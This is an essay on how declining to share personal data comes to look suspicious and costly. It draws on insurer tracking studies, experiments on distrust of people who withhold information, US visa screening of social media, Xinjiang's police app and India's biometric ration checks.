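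The next step, in which staying silent raises a person's price, did not happen. Only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program. Those who declined paid the same base price as those who accepted, and the insurer did not raise that price when it introduced tracking.

One reason was that people disliked being tracked. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have needed to gain $93, or about 12 percent of a year's premium, to accept it. That figure combines the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding. The discount at renewal was typically about 7 percent, though it also applied to later renewals.

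Regulators and competitors also protected people who declined. The insurer held its base price steady mainly because some state regulators objected to price increases of any kind. Jin and Vasserman modeled the market to estimate what the insurer would have charged without that constraint. The most profitable plan raised the price for untracked drivers by only 2.7 percent and gave a 22.1 percent discount for signing up. With a bigger surcharge, the insurer would have lost too many customers to rivals that did not consider whether drivers had been tracked.

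This is good evidence that unraveling can stall for years, but the conditions favored refusers. In the three states Jin and Vasserman used in their model, no other insurer offered tracking until the second half of 2016. They expected similar programs at rival companies to make little difference because so few drivers signed up. Many more do now. The AI governance researcher Steven Veld (2026) writes in *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* that over 21 million US drivers share driving data with insurers. A driver who dislikes her insurer's surcharge may find that the next company also wants to track her.

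No comparable study seems to exist of what decliners have paid since 2016. Customers would find it hard to tell whether they were being charged extra for declining. If an insurer raises everyone's price by 10 percent and then offers about 10 percent off for tracking, it has imposed a surcharge on refusers while advertising only a discount. California lawmakers have been considering a bill, AB 311, that would let insurers monitor drivers in exchange for possible discounts, as CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026) reported in July. The state's Insurance Department and consumer and privacy advocates opposed it.

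### Whether people think the worst of silence

Real people may be less sceptical than the buyer of oranges. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which one player held a piece of information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and the other had to judge what it was. Players revealed good news but often withheld bad news. Keeping quiet worked because many of the players judging were not suspicious enough, at least when they did not repeatedly find out how wrong they had been. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly guessed how the others would react.

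This helps people with something to hide more than it helps anyone else. It probably offers little protection against an insurer or a lender, which sees thousands of cases and can check how often people who stayed silent went on to claim or default. Someone choosing a lodger or a babysitter gets far less feedback. An abstract game may also leave out the distrust that people feel toward someone who won't answer a personal question.

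In *Personal Information Disclosure under Competition for Benefits*, Ackfeld and Güth (2023) used more personal material. Participants answered twelve questions, such as whether lying is sometimes acceptable and whether it is ever acceptable to read a friend's messages. Two of them then competed for the power to divide a sum of money. In some groups, a third participant picked one of the two after seeing whichever answers they chose to reveal. In others, the choice was random.

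People revealed about twice as much when it could help them win. In half of the groups, competitors could see how much the other had disclosed and then revise their own choice. Where the competition was real, people who had held back then revealed more, and they reported feeling more compelled to. They were like the $400 and $500 drivers, who gave in only after other people's choices had made silence costly.

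Revealing more improved a competitor's chances of being picked. But the competitors who revealed more were not more generous with the money, so the third participant was rewarding openness that gave him little of the information he needed. Pressure to disclose can evidently arise even when the information is not very useful.

Other experiments have found less unraveling than the theory predicts. Ackfeld and Güth mention one by Volker Benndorf and colleagues that tested two versions of the same game, one described in neutral terms and the other as a matter of health. Participants disclosed less than predicted in both, especially the health version.

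### People with nothing to hide

In the ten-driver example everyone dislikes tracking equally, so the silent drivers are always the costly ones. Real dislikes vary. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates two reasons for refusing to share data. Some people value privacy for its own sake, while others expect to get worse treatment if a company learns the truth about them. In her model a person shares when

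P > c + ΔT

where P is what the company pays for the data, c is the value the person puts on privacy itself, and ΔT is what she gains by hiding. That gain is the treatment a silent person gets minus the treatment she would get if the company saw her data. For someone with a good record, ΔT is negative. If c were zero for everyone, only people who gained by hiding would need paying to share, and a refusal would say a lot about them.

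To measure c, Lin ran an experiment in which participants answered questions and only then decided whether to share the answers with a company, so she could see what the refusers were withholding. She varied the payment and whether the answers would affect how the company treated participants. On average, people valued the privacy of a single fact about themselves, for its own sake, at between $0.14 and $2.37, depending on the fact. At the 95th percentile, the values ranged from $2.19 to $5.08.

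People whose plans to buy something would have earned them worse treatment were more likely to keep those plans private, which fits the usual suspicion that people who stay silent have something to hide. Income showed the opposite pattern, as people who stood to gain by revealing it were more likely to withhold it. When Lin simulated a company that tailored its prices to each customer, knowing who had refused to share data improved the company's targeting only slightly, because the refusers differed too much from one another.

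Lin's participants were deciding about a few facts for small sums, so her dollar figures don't measure how much people value a complete record of their lives. But people also refuse on principle when more is at stake. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made SAT scores optional. Applicants with the highest scores sent them in, but women and African Americans were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers guessed that many of them thought the test was unfair.

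When a driver with a good record stays silent, the price falls for everyone else who does. Suppose the $100 driver hates tracking so much that no discount will persuade her to accept it. Her low cost pulls down the average for the silent group, and the $500 driver is then better off declining too. In the end, seven silent drivers pay about $657 each, instead of five paying $800. She pays $557 more than she costs, and most of that lowers premiums for worse drivers who also declined.

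The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study helped one another less. Safer drivers minded tracking less, so refusing it was some evidence of higher risk. Drivers who completed the program later had 22 percent fewer claims than those who stayed out. Even so, the worst-scoring fifth of those who completed it were about 40 percent riskier than the average person who stayed out.

### AI assistants as character witnesses

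Veld thinks tracked drivers are an early sign of something much larger. People already connect AI assistants to their email, medical records and bank accounts because the assistants are more useful that way, and some wear devices that record their whole day. An assistant that knows so much, he argues, could write its user a character reference attesting that she is reliable at work, committed as a friend or partner, and honest about money. He predicts that people who expect a good reference will ask for one and show it to employers, landlords or dates. Then those who expect slightly weaker ones will follow, and eventually having no reference will look suspicious.

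He also explains why this hasn't happened yet. Gathering proof of good character takes effort, and much of the proof is unconvincing because people can embellish a résumé or choose what they post. The internet put a great deal of personal information online without solving either problem. Veld expects AI to solve both, because an assistant can read everything with little effort and its user cannot easily fake a whole life. Peppet's personal prospectus was a folder of records that someone else had to interpret, whereas Veld's assistant would also interpret the records.

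Two of Veld's precedents are weaker than they look. He says that more than 700 million people have accounts with Zhima Credit, a Chinese service that scores its users and offers perks to those who score well. But the number of accounts does not show how people without accounts are treated. He also points to American credit scores, which nobody is legally required to have but which people need for loans and housing. Credit bureaus compile those scores from lenders' reports, whether or not the borrower volunteers anything, so the scores did not come about through unraveling.

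Veld is right that a one-click reference takes less paperwork than any job application. But many drivers who stayed out of the tracking program disliked being watched, and paperwork was not the main obstacle for most of them, since the device came in the mail and plugged into the car. An assistant that reports on friendships and drinking habits could be much more unpleasant than a device that reports on braking. Veld expects resistance to fade because the first uses will be narrow, such as a contractor confirming past projects or a dating app checking a profile. Ackfeld and Güth's experiment gives him some support, since reluctant people did give way when they saw a rival disclose more.

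Accuracy is a bigger problem for his argument. The insurer could compare its tracking scores with later accidents, and drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29 percent more claims in the next period. It is unclear how anyone would check a reference for loyalty or honesty. Employers could perhaps check whether recommended workers stayed and did well, but nobody keeps similar records of friendships. Veld describes what will happen once people trust an AI's judgments of character, but he gives no evidence that those judgments predict how people behave.

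People may trust references before the references are reliable, which would hurt those who refuse to get one. Perfectly rational employers would give little weight to an unreliable reference or to its absence. But the participants who chose between competitors in Ackfeld and Güth's experiment still preferred the more open one. Employers who did the same would pressure everyone to get a reference, however poor the references were.

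Users could also try to game the assistant, most obviously by switching it on while they work and off while they drink. Veld replies that this will get harder as people rely on their assistants for more, and that employers will give more weight to references based on fuller access. The tracked drivers behaved better while the device was in the car and worse once it was gone, yet their scores still predicted their later claims. Behaving better than usual for a few months therefore makes a record less accurate, but not useless.

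Gaps in the record are harder to interpret. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unraveling fails when nobody knows how much evidence a person has and she cannot prove that she has no more. A landlord who sees a thin record from an applicant's assistant cannot tell whether she filtered it or rarely uses the assistant. As long as many people have no assistant, or use one only for recipes, silence remains ambiguous, which protects people who withhold information. That protection weakens as constant use becomes normal, and then the people who suffer most may be those who never had an assistant and cannot prove it.

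A user might also tell the assistant what to leave out. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents, built on seven models, that held personal information, such as the fact that someone was unprepared. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 percent of the agents disclosed it. Changing one sentence to give a moderate instruction cut this to 29 percent, and a strict one cut it to 1 percent. These agents were not writing character references, but the result suggests that a reference's candor depends on the instructions the assistant was given. An employer would want to know who wrote them. A reference written under the user's own instructions is worth little more than her word, but she may stop telling her assistant things if the employer writes them. Veld notes that a few AI companies, governments or decentralized networks could control the system, and regards the choice as very important for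 how power is distributed.

Whether a refuser could go elsewhere would depend on the market. Drivers who declined tracking had other insurers, so their own insurer could not penalize them much. A landlord with twenty applicants for an apartment loses nothing by ignoring those without a reference, but an employer desperate for nurses would be foolish to do the same. Veld's prediction is most plausible where many people compete for a few places, and least plausible where sellers compete for customers.

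AI could also make it easier to stay anonymous. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, describes agents that would browse, pay, take delivery and write reviews for a customer without revealing who she is. If enough people shopped this way, a store would have little reason to think an anonymous buyer was hiding something. The article allows for a dispute over whether retailers may refuse to deal with such agents. Renting an apartment this way would be harder, since the landlord will eventually want to know who is moving in.

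## How suspicion falls on people who withhold data

An insurer that charges untracked drivers more is guessing what they will cost, but people who ask a personal question and get no answer often judge more broadly whether the other person can be trusted at all. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on such judgments. Governments have also written such suspicion into their procedures, most harshly in China's Xinjiang region.

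### What people think of someone who won't answer

In the first experiment, participants read two questionnaires, supposedly from potential dates, about five kinds of bad behavior, such as stealing and insurance fraud. The "revealer" gave the same answer to all five questions. The "hider" gave that answer to three and ticked "choose not to answer" for the other two. Almost 80 percent of participants preferred the revealer, according to Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*. Participants preferred the revealer even when the revealer admitted to doing all five things frequently, which meant the hider could not be worse and might well be better. In one such comparison, 64 percent of 126 participants would rather date someone who usually kept quiet about having a sexually transmitted disease than someone who declined to answer the question, according to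 Akpan (2016) in *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release*.

In another experiment, 178 people acted as employers choosing between two job applicants. Both applicants had been asked for the lowest grade they ever got on a final exam. One admitted to an F and the other chose not to answer, and 89 percent of the employers picked the one who admitted to the F.

Participants guessed a significantly higher worst exam score, from 0 to 100, for the hider than for the other applicant, yet they trusted the hider less. Leslie John, who led the research, had expected them to assume the worst about the missing grade, but she told the Harvard Gazette, in *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), that this did not explain the result. Akpan writes that participants thought both applicants had probably failed, which fits if they imagined a higher failing score for the hider.

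In the theory of unraveling, withholding information hurts people because others assume the facts are bad. These employers assumed the facts were somewhat better, but held the withholding itself against the applicant. In Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, such generous assumptions helped people who withheld information. They would not help a job applicant whose employer thinks his grades are probably fine but considers him probably untrustworthy for withholding them.

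John and her colleagues also tested distrust with real money. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and the partner decided how much to return. If the partner returns half, a player who sends all $5 ends up with $7.50, while one who sends $2 ends up with $6. Before deciding, the player saw whether his partner had answered some personal questions. Players sent less to partners who had hidden their answers, and got less back as a result. The researchers had randomly assigned partners to hide or reveal their answers, so hiding was no sign of how generous a partner would be.

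Participants even thought less of people for hiding good deeds. In a version of the dating experiment about giving blood or money to charity, some answers were missing because the date had withheld them and others because of a computer glitch. Participants felt somewhat warmer toward dates whose answers were lost to the glitch, but still preferred those whose answers were complete. People therefore seem to judge a refuser both for the missing information and for choosing to withhold it, and they may also think less of someone who has little data through no choice of their own.

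People do not expect to lose trust by withholding information. The researchers asked 103 participants to imagine that they had smoked marijuana and faced a question about drug use on a job application. Seventy percent chose not to answer, although a similar group playing employers preferred an applicant who said yes to one who didn't answer. John suspects that people learn to withhold because they see the listener's shock when they confess something embarrassing, but rarely see the loss of trust when they dodge a question.

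This penalty depends on the other person expecting an answer. John points out that an applicant who has used drugs does better to keep quiet if nobody asks, at least in the short run, because the interviewer will not notice the omission. A woman without a smartphone is hiding nothing from her neighbors, but she may seem to be hiding something when a form requires her mobile number. Designers can make the same silence more or less conspicuous. Discover Magazine reports that when a member of the dating site Match.com skipped a question, the profile displayed "I'll tell you later!"

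These experiments are better evidence that distrust arises easily than that it decides who gets a job. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and participants compared only two people who were otherwise nearly identical. A real employer would also see work histories and references, which might outweigh one blank answer. Cait Lamberton, a consumer researcher who was not involved in the experiments, told Akpan that employers may like a candidate's frankness and still not hire him.

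### Private accounts and US visas

In June 2025 the US government started asking every foreign student who applied for a visa to make their social media profiles public. The State Department sent the instructions to its embassies and consulates in a cable on June 18. The public version, the U.S. Department of State's *Action Request* (2025), is a transcription of a copy that circulated among immigration lawyers. The University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* describes the same guidance to its students, who must list every profile they used in the past five years and set them all to "public".

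Under the cable, a consular officer first interviews a student or exchange visitor as usual. If the applicant qualifies, the officer provisionally refuses the visa, asks the applicant to make all accounts public, and warns that limited access "could be construed as an effort to evade or hide certain activity". The officer then checks the applicant's whole online presence, including what appears in databases and search engines, for hostility toward the United States, support for terrorism or antisemitic harassment, and anything that contradicts the application.

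If an account stays private, the officer must consider whether this "reflects evasiveness or otherwise calls into question the applicant's credibility". The officer may decide that it does neither, but the cable also reminds officers to refuse anyone whose credibility does not completely satisfy them. The UK Border Agency's DNA protocol, which Benjamin criticized, at least required other compelling evidence before a caseworker could hold a refusal to give DNA against an asylum seeker. A consular officer can refuse an applicant because of a doubt alone, and a private account may be enough to raise that doubt.

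The cable also lets officers ask local staff for context when judging the credibility of applicants who seem to have no online presence. This could help a student from a town where few people her age use Instagram, since a local colleague can explain that not having an account is normal there. It also means an applicant can come under scrutiny without having withheld anything.

The U.S. Department of State has since extended the instruction well beyond students. Its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) added H-1B skilled workers and their families from December 15, 2025. Its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added fiancés, religious workers and several smaller groups from March 30, 2026, including applicants for the T and U visas, which are for victims of trafficking and other crimes. In August, Reuters reported that journalists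 would be next, in a story The Express Tribune carried as *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026). The department then added foreign media representatives from October 1, along with Canadian and Mexican professionals who come under the North American trade agreement.

These announcements confirm the demand for public profiles, but the passage about evasiveness comes from the cable. When the latest extension took effect, IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) noted that the department had not explained exactly how it would evaluate applicants' posts. It is also unclear how often officers have refused a visa because of a private account.

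Duke Law's *US State Dept. Review of Social Media for Foreign Student Visa Applicants* reports that students responded by deleting posts, censoring themselves and withdrawing from activism. The rule may therefore favor the wrong kind of secrecy, because a student who deletes her political posts and then makes her account public looks cooperative, while one who keeps her posts but shows them only to friends looks evasive. Officers take screenshots of relevant material in case it later disappears, but they can't capture what an applicant removed before they looked.

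### Dropping out of sight in Xinjiang

The clearest official record of suspicion toward people who give up a device comes from Xinjiang, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data about residents and pick out people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app officers use to access this system and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a Berlin security company.

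On one screen, officers record a person's details and choose from 36 "person types" that deserve special attention. One type is a person who used to have a smartphone but has stopped using one or now uses only a basic phone. Another is someone who does not socialize with neighbors and seldom uses the front door. Officers can also mark a person who, for no apparent reason, does not take up government benefits or join activities organized by the Communist Party. Some of the dumbphone users whom Rothschild and Lindqvist interviewed would fit the first type exactly.

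The system also sends an officer to find out why when it loses track of a phone, an identity card or a car. For a missing car, the officer picks a reason from a menu, such as the owner having sold it, lent it to someone or left it unused. The menu for identity cards includes going away to school, being in the hospital and being "subjected to political education", so the system can lose track of a person because the state has locked them up. After choosing a reason, the officer notes whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

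People who kept their phones could come under suspicion for making themselves harder to monitor. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online. Mismatched records could also raise suspicion. A student abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said an official called her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said eleven years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up. She then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

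The app shows whom officers were told to look for in late 2017, when the developers released this version. It doesn't show how many people the police investigated or detained for giving up a smartphone, because Human Rights Watch never logged in or connected to the system's servers. Human Rights Watch corrected a claim about which company's facial recognition the app used, as Ordonez and Jung (2019) note in *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens*, but the error doesn't affect the list of person types. Being flagged could be very dangerous. Credible estimates put the number of people in Xinjiang's political education camps at up to one million, and Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), which draws on a leaked list of detainees, describes the police program as arbitrarily selecting Turkic Muslims for possible detention.

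US visa officers and Xinjiang police are both instructed to treat a missing record as a reason to question someone's character, even when that person has done nothing unlawful. Their powers are very different, though, and a visa applicant in Delhi can decide not to travel.

### A pregnancy paid for in cash

In 2013, Janet Vertesi, a sociologist of technology, tried to keep advertisers from learning that she was pregnant. *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data* (Vertesi, 2014) describes how she kept the news off social media and out of the sales records that retailers like Target search for signs of pregnancy. She paid cash for everything from vitamins to maternity clothes, turned down loyalty cards, and browsed baby websites through Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from. She also asked friends and relatives to post nothing about the pregnancy, and unfriended an uncle who congratulated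 her in a Facebook message.

For larger purchases, she opened an Amazon account under a separate email address, funded it with gift cards bought with cash, and had parcels sent to a locker. When her husband went to buy enough cards for a stroller, he saw a notice that the store could limit purchases of prepaid cards and had an "obligation to report excessive transactions to the authorities".

Vertesi does not say that anybody reported the couple. She had joked to her family that she was probably on a watch list, and she complains that her precautions, taken together, looked like the habits of a criminal. She evidently found the precautions bearable, because she later wrote in the Miami Herald that she had kept avoiding tracking for nine years. The store had a sensible reason for its notice, since criminals do use gift cards to move money. Whether it was reasonable to suspect a customer like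 Vertesi's husband depends on how many other people use cash to buy enough gift cards to pay for a stroller.

### How many refusers are offenders

In a hypothetical city of one million people, one person in 1,000 is an offender, and 60 percent of the offenders opt out of a tracking system. That makes 600 offenders who opt out. The chance that someone who opts out is an offender depends on how many innocent people also opt out.

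| Share of innocent people who opt out | Innocent refusers | Offenders who refuse | Offenders as a share of all refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,500 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 600 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 600 | 11% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 600 | 55% |

If 5 percent of innocent people opt out, a person who opts out is about twelve times as likely as the average resident to be an offender, but almost 99 percent of people who opt out are innocent. An official who knew only that most offenders opt out might easily conclude, wrongly, that most people who opt out are offenders.

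If only 0.5 percent of innocent people opt out, the share of offenders among refusers rises to 11 percent, though about nine in ten refusers are still innocent. The remaining refusers have not changed their behavior or their reasons. They look worse because other people have stopped refusing, perhaps after the system became more convenient. A refuser is more likely than not to be an offender only when innocent refusal is extremely rare, as in the bottom row. For the same reason, ordinary people who refuse can make refusal less suspicious for those who have the most to fear from being noticed.

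An old habit can therefore become suspicious even if nobody adopted it for a bad reason. A man who carried a basic phone in 2005 was one of hundreds of millions. If he carries the same phone today, he belongs to a much smaller group, and an officer who knows nothing else about him has more reason to wonder why.

For most kinds of refusal, nobody knows how many refusers are innocent and how many are offenders. Innocent refusers are hard to count, and offenders are harder because the police can count only those they catch, who may be worse at hiding than the rest.

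Combining several signs makes it even easier to go wrong. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an offender, and that 60 percent of offenders and 5 percent of innocent people have each of three of Vertesi's habits: using Tor, paying cash and buying gift cards. If the habits were unrelated within each group, each would multiply the odds of being an offender by 12, and a person with all three would have a 63 percent chance of being one. But the habits go together, because someone who wants privacy from advertisers has a reason for all of them. In the extreme case, the same 60 percent of offenders and the same 5 percent of innocent people have all three. A person with all three habits then has a 1.2 percent chance of being an offender, the same as if only one habit were known.

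### When a weak signal justifies a question

A security official could accept all of this and still want to look more closely at refusers. Even if he doesn't think they are probably guilty, he may think his time is better spent on them than on people picked at random. In the city where 5 percent of innocent people opt out, questioning all 50,550 refusers would reach 600 offenders, while questioning the same number of residents at random would reach about 51. According to the cable, officers should also settle their doubts before issuing a visa because removing foreigners from the United States is slow and expensive.

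The reply is sound within limits, and the case for questioning someone gets stronger as the possible harm increases. A 1.2 percent chance that someone is evading bus fares hardly justifies an interview, but the same chance would be alarming if Bostrom's worst fears came true and one person could destroy a city.

Grounds for questioning people who opt out are not enough to punish them. Suppose the interview correctly identifies 90 percent of the offenders and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the innocent. It would then flag 540 offenders and about 2,500 innocent people. Fewer than one in five of the people who had both opted out and failed the interview would be offenders. Failing might justify checking their documents, but it would be a poor basis for detention.

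Opting out is useful as a signal only if it still helps identify offenders after they learn that it draws suspicion. If half of the offenders who opt out started taking part to avoid attention, the share of offenders among refusers would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, while just as many innocent people would face questions. Visa applicants can easily open a dull public account and keep their real conversations elsewhere, but someone who gave up her phone for religious reasons cannot adapt as easily.

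An innocent person also needs a way to answer suspicion without giving up what she wanted to keep private. Senator Merkley could do this at the airport by showing his ID card. A visa applicant with a private account is asked to make it public, so the simplest way to remove the suspicion is to comply. An officer could instead ask why the account is private and check the answer against the applicant's school records or job history. The cable mentions follow-up interviews when officers find potentially derogatory information, and officers could also use these interviews for applicants with private accounts.

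Asking why a person withheld data helps only if the asker is willing to believe a good answer. Experiments by John and colleagues give some reason to doubt that askers will be, since participants distrusted people whose silence meant nothing. Trained officers may do better, but they seldom find out when they have turned away an honest applicant, so experience won't necessarily correct them.

In Xinjiang, people could be detained even after giving officials a convincing explanation. Human Rights Watch spoke to a woman it calls Inzhu, who lived abroad and whose husband traveled regularly to the region. Officials there found WhatsApp on his phone, and he explained that new phones in the country where he lived came with it preinstalled. They asked for a receipt, and Inzhu sent him one for the phone. Shortly afterward, the authorities took him to a political education camp.

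## Which services people lose when they refuse or fail a digital check

Most people who refuse or fail a digital check are dealing with a clerk, a shopkeeper or a website, and they risk losing a service rather than their freedom. Staff may turn them away, as Delta's gate staff were ready to do with Mathur. A company may offer them less, as when a website switches off some features for users who won't prove their age. It may charge them more, as an insurer does when it gives discounts only to drivers who accept tracking. Or someone may check them by hand, which can take longer, and a person who has to make repeated trips to a distant office may give up and lose the service.

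The most careful measurements come from India, where governments have required people to pass fingerprint or face checks to collect food they have a legal right to. These measurements mostly cover people who could not pass the check, and much less is known about people who refused it.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to poor households through local ration shops, at 10 to 20 percent of the market price. The low price tempts dealers to sell the grain on the open market instead. By one estimate, 42 percent of the grain nationwide did not reach the intended households in 2011–12. From August 2016, the state of Jharkhand tried to stop this by putting fingerprint readers in its ration shops. To keep buying, a household had to link its ration card to the Aadhaar number of at least one member, a national identity number tied to that person's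 biometric records.

When a household came to collect grain, the dealer typed in the household's card number, and in most shops the machine listed the members with linked Aadhaar numbers. One of them pressed a finger to the reader. After three failed attempts, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message. This helped people with worn fingertips who had a working phone, but not households with no linked member, and the state provided no manual override. Under the old system, any member of the household could collect the grain by showing a paper card, and neighbors sometimes collected it for one another.

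For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the readers in random order across 132 sub-districts, with 87 getting them early and 45 later. The sub-districts were in ten districts, chosen to represent an area with 15.1 million beneficiaries. The researchers surveyed a panel of 3,840 households and compared their answers with government records of the grain sent to each shop. Between January and March 2017, about 91 percent of households in the early areas said their shop was using the reader, against 6 percent in the others, so comparing the two groups gives a good estimate of the readers' effects.

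On average, the digital checks changed very little. The government spent no less, about as much grain went missing, and the typical household received as much as before. Collecting the grain cost a household 48 rupees a month in time and fares, up from 41, and wasted trips doubled from about one every eight months to one every four.

A minority of households did much worse. The share that received nothing at all in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points, though that estimate is weak on its own because it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence is firmer for the 23 percent of households that had not linked their cards before the rollout. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, from roughly 20 to 30 percent, while linked households saw no significant change. Since 23 percent of 10 points is 2.3 points, the unlinked households account for nearly all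 of the effect. They were also poorer and less educated. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that the worst results were in places with weak phone signals, where critics had expected them.

If the same rate held across the wider area, the fingerprint requirement cut off just under 300,000 people. Under the old system of paper cards, which some areas still used, 15 percent of households also got no grain in a given month. Nearly all of these were real households that wanted their grain.

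### When the state cut the shops' deliveries

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a process called reconciliation. Until then, a shop had received a full month's supply whether or not the dealer had given out the last one. If a dealer received full deliveries for eight months but handed out only 85 percent of the grain, the records would show 120 percent of a month's supply left in his storeroom, so the state would send him nothing. If he had already sold that grain on the side, the shop would not have enough for his customers.

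The state started reconciliation everywhere at once, so Muralidharan and colleagues estimated its effects by comparing deliveries and receipts with their earlier trend. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the new rule did not cover, showed no similar drop. The random rollout of the readers still helped with the estimate, because shops that got readers early had to account for eleven months of recorded surplus, compared with only two months for shops that got them late.

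| | Fingerprint checks | Reconciliation, early readers | Reconciliation, late readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of goods the state sent | Up about 2% | Rice and wheat down 37% | Rice and wheat down 19% |
| Part of the fall borne by beneficiaries | No fall | 34% | 22% |
| Change in share of households receiving nothing | Up 2.4 points | Up 13 points | Up 4.3 points |

Reconciliation cut off an estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million people in its first month. Adding the 300,000 cut off by fingerprint checks gives the study's headline total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost their rations at some point. Quoting that total as the number shut out by biometrics overstates the effect of the checks at least fivefold.

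Most cards had a linked number by then, so most of the people who lost food to reconciliation could probably have passed the fingerprint check. Some customers also confirmed by fingerprint that they had received more grain than the dealer gave them. They had a reason to do so, because the shop's delivery the next month depended on how much they acknowledged receiving. The government's records therefore showed people collecting food they never got.

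Reconciliation reduced theft, and Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that it could have done so without hurting customers. If the state had written off the grain already missing and held dealers responsible only for new deliveries, losses would have fallen by about three quarters. This estimate is an extrapolation from shops with different amounts of recorded surplus, though many shops had little surplus to begin with. Jharkhand suspended the policy after four months because both dealers and customers disliked it.

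Some households lost their ration cards altogether. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 cards, 6 percent of the total. It deleted 36 percent of unlinked cards but only 2 percent of linked ones, and 88 percent of the deleted cards belonged to real households. Deletions have continued nationwide. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* names electronic identity checks as a major reason for the 24.9 million deletions. It also describes Sakina Begum, who sells plastic cutlery from her home in Mumbai and has no smartphone. She completed the check in July 2025 after three visits to her ration shop, but has received no grain since. The shopkeeper told her that her card had been cancelled but didn't know why.

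### Why Andhra Pradesh did better

The same three economists had earlier studied biometric "Smartcards" for welfare payments in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The government introduced the cards over several years and let staff pay by hand anyone who could not authenticate. Two years after the rollout, fewer than half of all payments used a biometric check. Theft still fell, beneficiaries were no worse off, and they received the money saved. In surveys, 93 percent of beneficiaries viewed the Smartcards favorably, compared with 44 percent for Jharkhand's system.

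In Andhra Pradesh, there were still gains even though half the payments were made by hand, which may let corrupt officials keep stealing.

The contrast between the states suggests that overrides help, but the states also differed in other ways. Andhra Pradesh paid cash rather than grain, had more fake beneficiaries to remove, moved more slowly and cared more about improving the service than about saving money. Better evidence for overrides comes from Jharkhand itself, where the fingerprint checks hurt the households that a manual route would have reached and had little effect on the others.

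### Face scans for mothers and infants

India has since made a similar choice in another food program. Its village childcare centers, called anganwadis, give take-home rations to pregnant women, nursing mothers, adolescent girls and children under three. Their workers record everything in a government phone app, the Poshan Tracker. On July 1, 2025, the government made face matching mandatory for these rations. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that an update to the app removed the button that let workers skip the scan.

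According to an official description carried by 5 Dariya News, a woman first enrolls by confirming her Aadhaar details and having a live photo taken, and the app then matches her face when she collects her ration. Enrollment happens only once, according to LatestLY, while matching can happen every month, with or without an internet connection. Enrollment requires a one-time password sent to the mobile number on the woman's Aadhaar record, and in many families that phone belongs to the husband.

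*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand who no longer resembled her Aadhaar photo, taken when she was 18. Her husband had the phone with him at a construction site in Delhi. She lost her place on the list ten weeks after giving birth. Another woman, in Bihar, was anemic and nine months pregnant and had gone without rations for four months. She had twice traveled four kilometers to update her photo, but both times staff told her the server was down. She pointed out that her face would change again after the birth.

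Some workers find ways around the app. Shyamla Devi, who works at a center in Jharkhand, had orders to remove at least four children because their mothers had repeatedly failed the scan. She stretched her supplies and fed them anyway. That may get harder, because a supervisor warned workers in a message that future deliveries would depend on how many people had passed the face check. A worker who fed a child whose mother had failed the check would then have to take the food from somebody else's share, much as Jharkhand's ration customers received less food to make up for their dealers' missing stock.

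In August 2026, members of parliament asked the Ministry of Women and Child Development how many people had lost food or received it late because of these checks. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no number, but replied that 97.87 percent of the 43.7 million people eligible in June had completed the identity check and face match. It did not say whether the remaining 932,322 had received food. Completion rates varied widely between states. Karnataka had matched 99.94 percent of its beneficiaries, Kerala 90.91 percent and Arunachal Pradesh 74.99 percent.

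The Ministry of Women and Child Development has added several ways to pass the check. The app can match faces offline, and a woman who can't get to the center can nominate someone to collect for her. Since February 2026, pregnant and nursing women have also been able to register with a voter card, passport, bank passbook or ration card, if a supervisor approves. None of these gives a general right to collect food without the app. When a member of parliament asked whether people without phones or internet access still received every service, the ministry replied only that there were "no entry barriers" (*Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme*, 2025).

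### Did half of them go without food?

Rizwan also reports that nearly half of those eligible "had been locked out" by the end of 2025. The figure comes from the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Year End Review 2025*. According to the ministry, about 47.3 million people were eligible for take-home rations and 45.1 million had completed the identity check and face matching. In December, 27.9 million received a ration through face matching. Madhukalya's Deccan Herald report, *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme*, presented the 27.9 million figure as an achievement.

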